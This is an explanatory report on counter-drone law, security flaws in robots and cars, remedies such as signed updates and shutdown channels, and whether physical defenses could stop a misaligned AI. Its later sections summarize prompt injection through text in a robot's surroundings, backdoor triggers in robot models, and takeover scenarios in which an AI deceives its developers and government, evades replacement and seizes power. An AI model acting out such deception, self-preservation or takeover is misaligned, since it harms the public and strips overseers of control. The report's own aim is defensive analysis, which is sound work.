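Most drones that enter restricted airspace don't attack anything. Vincent reports that US Air Mobility Command wants software that sorts their operators into "careless, clueless, or criminal". The Pentagon's inspector general visited 10 US installations where drones had intruded and said the problem needed immediate attention. In the fall of 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*).

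Airports usually respond by stopping flights:

- Reagan National Airport in Washington paused flights briefly on September 16, 2026, after pilots on two aircraft reported a drone, according to ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026).
- Luxembourg's only airport closed for several hours on September 18, according to Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026). It closed again three days later, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings* (2026).
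- Cologne Bonn Airport in Germany suspended flights for about two and a half hours, and 15 passenger flights had to land elsewhere, according to Airways' *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*.

Stopping flights protects passengers from a collision, but it also lets anyone with a consumer drone close an airport. Even a mistaken sighting can close one. An airport with good sensors could reopen sooner, because staff could confirm that the drone had left. To prevent the closure, someone would have to stop the drone quickly, and in most places few people have the legal authority to do that.

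### Who may stop a drone in peacetime

In the United States, a drone is legally an aircraft, and destroying one is a federal crime unless Congress has made an exception. Federal law also bans private companies and local authorities from using jammers. A power company that sees a drone over its substation therefore can't jam it or shoot it down.

Congress has made several exceptions. In 2016 it let the armed forces act against drones that threaten certain military sites, such as those with nuclear weapons. In 2018 it gave similar powers to the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which protect federal buildings and major public events. Local police had to wait for federal help. After the attack on Russia, CSIS argued that better equipment wouldn't be enough, because using it at home required new legal authority and coordination among several federal agencies and local governments.

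US rules have since become less restrictive. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, lets state and local police stop drones that threaten places such as stadiums, prisons and critical infrastructure. Officers need federal training and approved equipment. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a policy that lets commanders act beyond a base's fence and treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat. Both changes matter in an attack like Ukraine's. A crew that had to wait for those drones to cross the fence would have had only seconds to respond.

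The US military has also taken on more of this work. *Contested Skies* (Fallon, 2026) reports that it countered cartel drones in High Eagle, an operation with Mexico, in what was essentially a law enforcement role. US law normally keeps soldiers out of police work, so a border operation doesn't establish what they would be allowed to do over Chicago.

EU rules cover how people fly drones, but each European country decides who may shoot one down. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider powers to do so. The next month, Britain's defense secretary announced plans to let troops shoot down drones near military bases. In Germany, the police are mainly responsible, and the constitution limits what the armed forces may do at home. In November 2025, the cabinet approved a bill that would let soldiers use weapons against drones when the police need help.

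Legal authority is useful only if someone nearby has equipment and knows how to use it. A trained police officer who is 20 minutes away can't stop a drone that arrives in three minutes. In August 2026, a year after the Pentagon set up a task force to coordinate counter-drone work, the task force still had "a ton of work to do", according to *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026).

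### Why it is harder to act over a city

Mutzari and colleagues warn that jamming may disrupt mobile phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, US officials considered jamming the drones that flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for 17 days in December 2023, but worried about disrupting emergency calls and Wi-Fi. They also considered directed energy, but the Federal Aviation Administration thought it was too dangerous for airliners.

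A drone that is shot down falls on whatever is below it. A 2-kilogram drone falling from 100 meters would hit the ground with up to about 2,000 joules of energy. Air resistance would reduce that, but a small fraction of that energy is enough to kill someone.

Whether to shoot therefore depends on how likely the drone is to be armed:

shoot if: chance that it is armed × deaths if it attacks > expected deaths from shooting it down

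Suppose an armed drone would kill 10 people in a crowd, and shooting any drone down over the crowd kills one bystander in every 100 cases. If the shot always works, the crew should fire when the chance that the drone is armed is above 1 in 1,000. The chance is well above that for a Shahed over Kyiv, but it could be well below that for a drone over a football match in a country with no history of drone attacks. US military installations report one or two incursions a day, or 365 to 730 a year. If these all happened over crowds and crews shot down every drone, about four to seven bystanders would die each year to stop flights that were probably mostly harmless.

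The best way to improve this decision is to learn more about the drone before it reaches the crowd. For example, police could check whether it is broadcasting a registration number or find its pilot. Catching it with a net or taking over its controls also reduces the danger to bystanders, though neither works against every drone. US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the country, has only recently begun to prepare for urban conditions. In September 2026 it was planning its first counter-drone demonstration in an urban area, according to *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* (Vincent, 2026).

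### Could small drones become weapons of mass destruction?

Choussat draws a much more alarming conclusion from the difficulty of defending cities. The July 2026 essay argues as follows:

1. Drones will soon be autonomous enough to attack people indiscriminately, if they aren't already.
2. Governments can't control the components.
3. Defenders can't cover a whole city.
4. So small drones could become weapons of mass destruction.

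Choussat expects such weapons to appeal most to weaker states that want to deter a stronger enemy. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over a city, and a biological weapon might infect the people who released it, but a state could confine a drone attack to one place. Terrorists might get the drones later.

**Autonomy.** The argument for the first premise is that attacking indiscriminately is easier than fighting a war, because the software doesn't have to tell friends from enemies. Choussat adds that since 2022 drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there, although drones with these abilities usually cost tens of thousands of dollars.

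The terrorism analyst Aaron Mannes's objection to an earlier version of the idea, that the necessary technology didn't exist, is out of date (TerrorWonk's *Drones as Cheap WMD* (2017)). Readers who commented on *Drone WMDs don’t need any new technology*, the version of Choussat's essay on the forum LessWrong, raise the stronger objection that making such a system reliable would take repeated testing, which is hard to do in secret. One successful strike on a gas station doesn't show that thousands of drones would work together the first time. Simulation could replace some of the tests, but probably not all. This premise is still the best supported of the three, because an attacker can accept a high failure rate.

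Drone parts are hard to control because small drones use the same chips and batteries as consumer products, and sanctions haven't kept such parts out of Russia. A government can't simply ban drones either, since they have many legitimate uses. But an attacker also has to produce and move the drones in large numbers, and a government can try to prevent an attack at those stages too.

Mannes was responding to a scenario with a million drones. Even at $20 each, the price of the cheapest toy Mannes could find, the drones would cost $20 million before any development, testing or transport. Mannes thought a state could afford a $100 million project but that terrorists usually couldn't. An attack with 10,000 drones would be more realistic but still 85 times the size of Ukraine's attack on the Russian bases.

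Choussat replies that terrorists wouldn't need to build the drones. Once several armies mass-produce them, groups could buy them on the black market or get them from a friendly state, as the Houthis in Yemen got Shahed-type drones. This is the best answer to the objection about production. If Choussat is right, governments should probably worry less about ordinary chips and more about who has access to finished military drones.

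**Discovery during preparation.** Police have more chances to discover a large plot, and arrests can stop an attack whatever weapon the plotters have chosen. In September 2026, British police arrested five men over an apparent plot to attack RAF Fairford, an air base that US forces use, but later said they would release them on bail (Reuters' *Suspected plot to attack UK's Fairford airbase, used by US* (2026)).

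Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 percent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot known to 50 people would stay secret 36 percent of the time, and one known to 10 would stay secret 82 percent of the time. AI may therefore help attackers most by reducing the number of people they need. Ukraine kept its operation secret for 18 months, partly because some of the truck drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. But Ukraine had a professional intelligence service and needed only 117 drones. Readers on LessWrong point out that the discovery of a shipment would put the whole country on alert, so an attacker might not get many attempts.

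Choussat's third premise is correct if it means no defense can protect every street. Buildings block a gunner's view and shield drones from microwave weapons. Defenders also have to install equipment in advance, which gives the attacker time to plan around it.

Short flying time also seriously limits the drones. A small FPV drone with a warhead usually flies for about 15 minutes, so at 60 kilometers per hour it has to take off within 15 kilometers of its target. One reader therefore suggests putting directed-energy weapons on coasts and borders near large cities. That could help against drones launched from a ship or across a border, but not against those already inside the country. The area within 15 kilometers of a target is about 700 square kilometers, which is too much to search without a tip. Choussat also thinks designers could get around the limited flying time.

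**Simple barriers.** Mannes asks what would happen if people went indoors. Walls and closed doors would stop many small drones, and people can get behind them without special equipment. A city would need a warning system and a public that knew what to do. Choussat responds that some drones could get into buildings and that people can't shelter for weeks without food or medical care. The second objection is serious, but it assumes that the threat would last for weeks and that soldiers and police couldn't clear any safe routes.

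Several readers object that terrorists have easier ways to kill people. Choussat accepts this may be true for a single attack but argues that drones could threaten far more people at once. That advantage matters more to a state seeking a deterrent than to a small group. But a state also has more to lose, because its enemies could retaliate if they found out who was responsible.

An attack that paralyzes a whole city therefore looks possible for a state but very difficult for a small group. Smaller attacks are much more plausible. Even Mannes thought terrorists might manage a few hundred drones, though not easily. If 200 drones attacked a stadium whose defenders had time for 40 interceptions, at least 160 would get through.

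## Keeping civilian robots and vehicles from being taken over

An attacker who takes over machines already working in a hospital or factory doesn't have to buy drones, hide them or get them past interceptors and nets, so defenders have to secure the machines themselves.

### RAND's warning

In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues called hijacked robots an "insider threat". Their RAND paper covers civilian robots, such as household robots, delivery vehicles and crop-spraying drones, and excludes those that states build for war. The table summarizes what they think each kind of attacker might do with hijacked civilian robots.

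| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Stalking or extorting a person or family | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack |
| Organized group | Threatening a rival group | A series of assaults | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| State | Threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | General warfare |

A person who hijacks a robot gains mainly safety and anonymity, because they can commit a crime from a distance. Groups and states also gain control of many robots at once. RAND's warning that one update could turn millions of robots hostile is plausible, because robots of the same model usually run the same software and get updates from the same company.

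Recovery could also be slow. People would stop trusting robots, and if robots had taken over repair work, few trained humans might be left to do it.

How much of this could happen now depends on how easy robots are to take over and what they can do afterward.

### Security failures in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way for anyone within Bluetooth range to take full control of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, without a password. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service also gave any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme says a hacked G1 could spread the attack to another in range, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

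Unitree fixed its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and released new firmware (the software built into the robot) on September 1. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked. An attack using UniPwn, an earlier flaw in Unitree robots, could also spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth, according to the blog The Production Agent. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* reports that researchers at a hacking event in Shanghai showed that an attack could spread even to nearby robots that weren't in active use.

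The largest exposure with a published device count involved Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum had a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service, but the certificates gave such broad permissions that one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region. A researcher bought two vacuums and used one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, this also gave access to the camera, a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature. Shark fixed the problem in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners didn't have to do anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

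Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, had a worse flaw. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it without logging in. Spain's national cybersecurity agency says nobody has reported a fix.

Cheaper products often lack even basic protection. In April 2026 the security company IOActive (2026) assessed three consumer robots and found that none had the controls it had recommended in 2017, such as encryption and authentication. One of them, an exoskeleton (a powered frame that a person wears), accepted motor commands from up to 70 meters away without checking who sent them.

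Cars have had similar failures. In January 2025, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed that a flaw in a Subaru employee website let them unlock and start customers' cars and see a year of location history. Subaru fixed it within a day of their report. The researchers didn't gain control of the steering or brakes. In 2015, however, two other researchers disabled a Jeep's transmission over the mobile network while it was on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

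In December 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of known flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that attackers could exploit 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws over a network without logging in. Only half had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent of flaws in AI software. Each flaw counts once, so a flaw in a rare laboratory robot counts as much as a flaw shared by a million robot vacuums.

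A flaw in a company's cloud service exposes the most machines, but the company can fix it for all of them at once, as Shark did. A flaw in the robot itself may expose only robots within Bluetooth range, but each one stays vulnerable until its owner installs an update. Unitree and Shark had time to respond because the people who found the flaws reported them, which an attacker would not have done.

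### Attacks that mislead the AI

An attacker may be able to take over a robot controlled by an AI model without breaking into its software. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes experiments in which text placed in a robot's surroundings changed its decisions. Making the model ignore instructions that it sees through its camera might protect a robot vacuum, but a driverless car has to obey road signs.

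An attacker might also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in one model so that a secret word made a robot dangerous. Ordinary tests could easily miss this because testers don't know the word. Attackers can also get in through add-ons. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* reports that since March 2026 the security company ESET has blocked more than 3,000 malicious "skills", add-ons that tell AI agents how to use tools.

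Models have become much better at refusing dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If each new attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 tries, so operators also need to lock out anyone who keeps trying. Refusals offer no protection once an attacker controls the robot's computer and can send commands straight to the motors.

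### What a hijacked robot could do today

The "millions of robots" in RAND's warning are mostly simple machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, most of them arms that can't leave their place on a production line. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. BMW says a humanoid has already helped produce more than 30,000 cars, according to Recorded Future (2026).

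| Machine | What a hijacker could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Spy on a home, get its Wi-Fi password | Small and weak |
| Factory arm | Injure someone within reach, stop production | Can't move around, often behind a fence |
| Humanoid | Approach and push people, spy, block a door | Few in service, unreliable hands |
| Connected car | Track its owner, unlock or start it | Remote services often can't steer |
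| Driverless vehicle | Cause a collision, block a road | Far fewer than ordinary cars |

Vehicles are the most dangerous of these machines because they are heavy and fast. A 35-kilogram humanoid walking at 2 meters per second has 70 joules of kinetic energy. A 2-tonne car at 50 kilometers per hour has more than 2,700 times as much.

How well AI can control a humanoid robot varies greatly with the task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

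Every model walked the robot to a goal on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but it succeeded in only about 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Tests on real robots also show that AI models' ability to control them is uneven but growing fast. The robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, 30 times each. The model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

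Robots do much better at a narrow job in a place their developers have prepared. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, Google DeepMind, 2026) introduces a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技 reports that a humanoid using the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with 96 percent success. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, and the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar building.

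A hijacker who needed one robot to complete three difficult steps, each with a 35 percent chance of success, would succeed about 4 percent of the time. If the hijacker controlled 1,000 robots, about 43 would complete all three steps. Poor reliability therefore protects people much better against a hijacker with one robot than against one with a fleet, although hundreds of failures would at least alert the owners.

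This protection may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and finds that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. If that pace continued for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and Playground says robots are still slow. But robots already in service could become more dangerous without hardware changes.

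Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a robot without a powerful onboard computer would be less useful to an AI attacker. This is less reassuring now that the AI can run in a data center and send commands over the internet. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, says that AI agents may soon be able to use any connected robot, though slow thinking and slow connections still delay their commands. An attacker may not even need an AI that can balance a humanoid, because many robots come with an already trained controller. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks by supervising such a controller.

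### RAND's remedies and what they cost

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in three layers. The first is safe design, so that a malfunctioning robot goes somewhere harmless and a person monitors dangerous steps. The second is security, to keep attackers out of the hardware and software. The third is law, including liability, mandatory standards and bans. They offer nine specific policies as examples and acknowledge that restrictions on robots nearly always have an economic cost.

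A manufacturer can sign each software update with a secret key and design the robot to install only updates with a valid signature. This is cheap and stops outsiders from altering the software. It doesn't help if an attacker steals the key or a government orders the manufacturer to cooperate. The second possibility is part of RAND's concern about China, where many of the leading humanoid robot makers are based.

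Manufacturers can reduce the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. If the first batch goes to 1 percent of a million robots, a fault that shows up quickly affects 10,000 of them. But gradual release also delays urgent security fixes for most robots, and a hidden trigger might not show up in the first batch.

Vermeer and colleagues would also require robots to update only while at rest and plugged into an authorized charging station. This prevents anyone from installing software over the air while the robot is working. But the station still gets updates from the manufacturer, so it would pass on a malicious update if it had a valid signature. A robot away from an authorized station for two weeks would also get no fixes during that time.

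**Wireless links.** A ban on wireless reception from unauthorized sources would have blocked the Bluetooth attack on the G1. It would also make phone apps and remote repairs harder to offer. RAND's other measures need their own wireless receivers for human control, keep-away signals and shutdown. Each receiver gives attackers another possible way in.

Limiting a robot's speed and force reduces the harm it can do if hijacked. Halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. The limits should be built into the motors or gears, because a hijacker can remove limits that exist only in software. A robot vacuum is still useful when slow, but a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed must be strong enough to lift an adult.

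**Limiting a robot to the abilities its job requires** also limits what a hacker can do with it. For example, someone who hacks a floor-cleaning robot without arms can't make it open a door. This follows a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, and it is probably the most dependable measure because it works even after a successful hack. But it conflicts with the commercial appeal of humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs. The limits also have to apply to hardware, because a robot with skillful hands and poor software may not stay harmless. *Embodied AI*, a 2025 policy paper, predicts that robots will advance quickly through better software.

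**Keep-away signals.** A refinery could broadcast a keep-out signal to robots, a form of geofencing. This would stop robots that are lost or malfunctioning. A hijacker with full control of a robot could make it ignore the signal unless a separate circuit enforced it. Anyone who could copy the signal could use it to keep delivery robots out of a hospital.

**Location beacons.** If robots broadcast their identity and location, a guard can tell an expected delivery from a stranger. A hijacked robot might keep sending its normal signal, so the beacon can't show who controls it. Beacons would also let stalkers follow someone's car, unless only authorized receivers could read them.

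**Limits on AI.** Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning artificial general intelligence from robot controllers and using specialized AI instead. This would have sacrificed less performance when they wrote. By November 2026, Playground ranked general language models first and second at robot control, ahead of every specialized system, so a ban that covered them would exclude the best controllers. A milder proposal would require a person to authorize any robot controller that such an AI built or downloaded. That person would need enough time and skill to check the software.

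RAND would ban robot vacuums from military command centers and the Oval Office but allow them in most homes and offices. A ban is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the robot's software. At some dangerous sites, though, a ban would put people at more risk. Recorded Future reports that Sellafield, a British nuclear site, is deploying four-legged robots to reduce workers' exposure to radiation.

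### A shutdown signal for every robot

A wireless shutdown is the hardest proposal to get right. If an attacker took over a fleet, authorities could use the shutdown to stop the robots without finding each one. But anyone who stole access to the channel could stop the same robots during an emergency. On Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, strangers connected to the robot's Wi-Fi could trigger the emergency stop, and another flaw could prevent the real operator from taking back control.

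The shutdown must work even when an attacker controls the robot's main computer. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors is much harder to disable remotely than a program. But a humanoid that loses power falls over, and a drone falls on anyone below. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want a malfunctioning robot to give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and finally to reaching a safe area. That requires working navigation software, which the hijacker may control. For a car, a separate braking circuit could be a reasonable compromise, since it could stop the car gradually even without steering it to the roadside.

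Whether a shared channel is worth having depends on two risks:

yearly benefit = chance of a mass hijacking × damage that the shutdown prevents

yearly cost = chance that someone steals the shutdown key × damage from stopping the fleet

Suppose a mass hijacking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the shutdown would prevent $10 billion of damage, for an expected benefit of $10 million a year. If stopping the whole fleet would do $500 million of damage, the shutdown channel does more harm than good once the yearly chance of theft exceeds 2 percent. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the example shows that weak security could make the channel a net danger.

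Manufacturers could give each group of robots its own shutdown key. With 100 keys, a thief who stole one could stop only 1 percent of the fleet. If each key were as easy to steal as a single fleet-wide key, thefts would be 100 times as common, so the average loss would stay about the same. The change would still be worthwhile, because a city can cope with a few stopped vehicles every year much better than with all of them stopping at once. Storing all 100 keys on one server would remove this advantage, but storing them separately would make it slower to stop a hijacked fleet.

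Another option is for robots to stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. A hijacker then can't keep a fleet running by blocking the shutdown command, but a jammer or an ordinary network failure could stop every robot. This design would suit a robot carrying hazardous chemicals better than one carrying medicine. A physical stop button avoids the problem of stolen keys, but someone has to get close enough to press it.

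### Making manufacturers do it

Many of these protections already exist for other products, but according to The Body Problem's *Designed In*, nobody has adopted them for home robots and humanoids. Buyers can't easily tell whether a robot verifies its updates, so a manufacturer that spends money on security may lose sales to one that doesn't. The law could correct this by setting a minimum security standard for all manufacturers. Vermeer and colleagues also want a dedicated authority to oversee robots, much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aviation.

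Rules are harder to enforce against a manufacturer that wants to evade them, and inspectors couldn't examine every robot. Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting early, while designs and standards are still easy to change. Europe has begun to act. The Production Agent reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory in 2027 and that its rules for high-risk AI in robots follow in 2028. It also reports that insurers are starting to ask for evidence that robots are safe.

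## Judging whether the defense would stop a misaligned AI

A net catches a drone whether a person or an AI sent it. But a misaligned AI might use biological weapons or hacking instead of drones, spend years gaining control of factories, or already control the defense systems. No AI has carried out a physical attack on its own initiative, so the evidence consists mainly of arguments, one detailed scenario and a few exercises.

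### The case that it would fail

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, by matching them in numbers and resources. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then do this much work:

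10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

People could still switch the computers off. Karnofsky expects AIs to get around this by setting up an "AI headquarters", property officially owned by human allies where AIs can run servers, build robots and develop weapons. They might also use drones that armies had already put under AI control. He assumes in the essay that AIs everywhere cooperate against people. His later *Success without dignity* calls danger from AI likely by default but not assured.

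These numbers are less alarming for air defense than they look. SkyFall, the Ukrainian interceptor maker, says trained pilots are its bottleneck. An extra 300 million pilots would remove that limit but wouldn't supply any aircraft. The headquarters would first have to build an industrial base. Police, banks and cloud computing companies would have more chances to stop that than any interceptor crew would.

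Well-behaved AIs might help people stop the dangerous ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would be enough, because an out-of-control AI has options that a well-behaved one lacks, such as stealing resources, lying to people and institutions, and causing wars, blackouts or pandemics. It also doesn't need agreement among people with different interests, whereas a well-behaved AI with a good plan for putting sensors on every roof would still need the owners' permission.

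The best-known detailed account of a takeover is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In the ending where humanity loses, events run as follows:

1. In late 2027, a misaligned AI wins the trust of its company and the US government.
2. In 2028, it persuades US commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. By the end of the year, AI-managed factories are making a million robots a month.
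3. In 2029, both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. The two AIs negotiate a peace and hand over to a joint successor, which is also misaligned.
4. In mid-2030, the successor releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die, and drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers.

Physical defense would matter only at the end of the scenario, so a country could have excellent drone defenses and lose control of AI before using them. The scenario puts people's last plausible chance of staying in control at December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple as expecting a longer gap, with an irreversible loss of control in one to five years but human extinction in 10 to 20. A paper discussed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for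 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists deception, programming and long-term planning among the abilities that could make a misaligned AI more dangerous, and interceptors can't stop any of those.

One scenario can't establish that a takeover would go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't particularly attached to it and explored many other branches. If an AI had no suitable biological weapon, or its weapon failed, drones and robots would matter much earlier.

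### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Joe Carlsmith's related proposal, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), is to use AI to harden the wider world against rogue AIs.

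Buterin first considers the biological attack. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5, which multiply to 18. A disease that each patient normally spreads to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one and die out. If these measures worked, they would do more to prevent the scenario's ending than any number of interceptors.

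The reply contains much less about drones. Buterin admits that the biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks such drones couldn't produce a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. The war in Ukraine is evidence that ordinary drones don't produce such a victory, since Russia has launched thousands a month without defeating Ukraine. It is much weaker evidence about tiny drones, which nobody has used in war, or about a surprise attack from inside a country.

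Buterin also argues that defenders don't have to win outright. If an attack would probably fail even in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position may decide not to risk it. Assuming that a failed attack is worth nothing to the AI, it would attack only if:

chance of success × value of winning > value of waiting

Suppose an AI values waiting 60 percent as much as winning. A defense that cuts its attack's chance of success from 80 to 50 percent would then deter it. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, it may value waiting only 5 percent as much as winning, and the same defense wouldn't deter it. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that is patient and doesn't expect to be replaced soon. Such an AI may use the time to get stronger, as the one in *AI 2027* does, so people benefit from the delay only if they use it to find and fix the misalignment.

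Kokotajlo responded point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that a real takeover would probably look more like a messy war than a clean strike, and that good defenses could prevent instant defeat. But he argues that surviving the initial attack isn't enough, because even if France secured its power grid against hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies.

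The two also disagree about whether defenders would have a comparable AI. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge or squeeze out their rivals, and fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replies in the same discussion that new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so a six-month delay seems manageable.

Ukraine took about 17 months to counter mass Shahed raids, which suggests that a six-month lead might not decide a contest over hardware. But Russia needed only three months to raise its production of jet drones about sixfold. An AI that could expand production that fast across many factories might not give a rival time to catch up.

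### Testing Buterin's three conditions

Buterin says the countermeasures can work only if local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defenses at once, and it doesn't control public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

**Local control** is partly in place. Each European country decides who may shoot down a drone, and the United States now lets trained state and local police do it. Ukraine's defense relies on many manufacturers, and some brigades rework their own drones.

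The equipment is more centralized than the authority to use it. US police must use federally approved systems, so thousands of departments could end up with the same few products. Ukraine's microphones send their data to a central computer. SpaceX aimed its Starlink cutoff at Russian users, but it also stopped interceptions on parts of the front. Buterin worries that governments will all come to depend on the software company Palantir. A city has only limited control over its interceptors if it can't run them without a distant company's software.

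**Defenses that an AI can't hack all at once** are harder to find. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good AI tools can find software flaws before release. In the meantime, an attacker that gets such tools first would have the advantage. That advantage could be large, since the flaw in Shark vacuums exposed hundreds of thousands of them at once. Military systems may be better protected, but there is little public evidence either way. Equipment also stays in use for years, so better software in new models wouldn't immediately protect the old ones.

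Nets, concrete and hand-aimed guns meet this condition because they contain no software. No public evidence shows that networked interceptors and radars meet it yet.

The third condition, **a public willing to defend itself**, looks strong in Ukraine, where charities bought early interceptors and engineers work directly with combat units. But Ukrainians can see who is attacking them, and people threatened by a misaligned AI might not. The AI in *AI 2027* is popular, useful and patient, and it gets what it wants through ordinary lobbying. Few people would pay for nets to protect themselves from an AI they trusted more than any other adviser.

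Buterin thinks it may be enough to give politicians, civil servants and programmers AI advisers that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo objects that nobody in the scenario knows how to build a loyal one. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Drone defenses have also been slow to arrive. Ukraine had 13 months' warning of Russia's jet drones and still hadn't mass-produced a defense when their use surged. If a country at war prepares that slowly for a known enemy, countries at peace will probably prepare even less for one that many people don't believe in.

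### If the attacker needs to win only once

Some writers on AI risk claim that the whole defense fails if an attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. For example, a country could be very good at stopping drones and still lose to an attacker with a virus that could kill nearly everyone.

As stated, the claim is true by definition, but it matters in practice. Suppose an AI could succeed with either a biological attack or a drone attack, and will try both. If biological defenses have a 50 percent chance of holding and drone defenses have a 90 percent chance, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that both hold. The table shows how that chance changes if the country improves one of the defenses.

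| Spending | Biological defenses hold | Drone defenses hold | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| On drone defenses | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| On biological defenses | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Cutting failures in drone defense by 90% helps far less than modestly improving the weaker defense. A government worried mainly about a misaligned AI should therefore check its defenses against disease before buying another layer of interceptors.

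It is much less certain that success in any one domain would be enough for a takeover. A hacker can switch off a power grid, but people can go to the substations and switch it back on unless something physically stops them. A pandemic could kill most of humanity and still leave the AI without workers to run its power plants, unless it already has robots. An AI may therefore need to succeed at several steps to take over. If there are four steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success, all four succeed only 24 percent of the time. Physical defense is most useful when it makes one of those steps harder, for example by protecting the crews who repair the grid.

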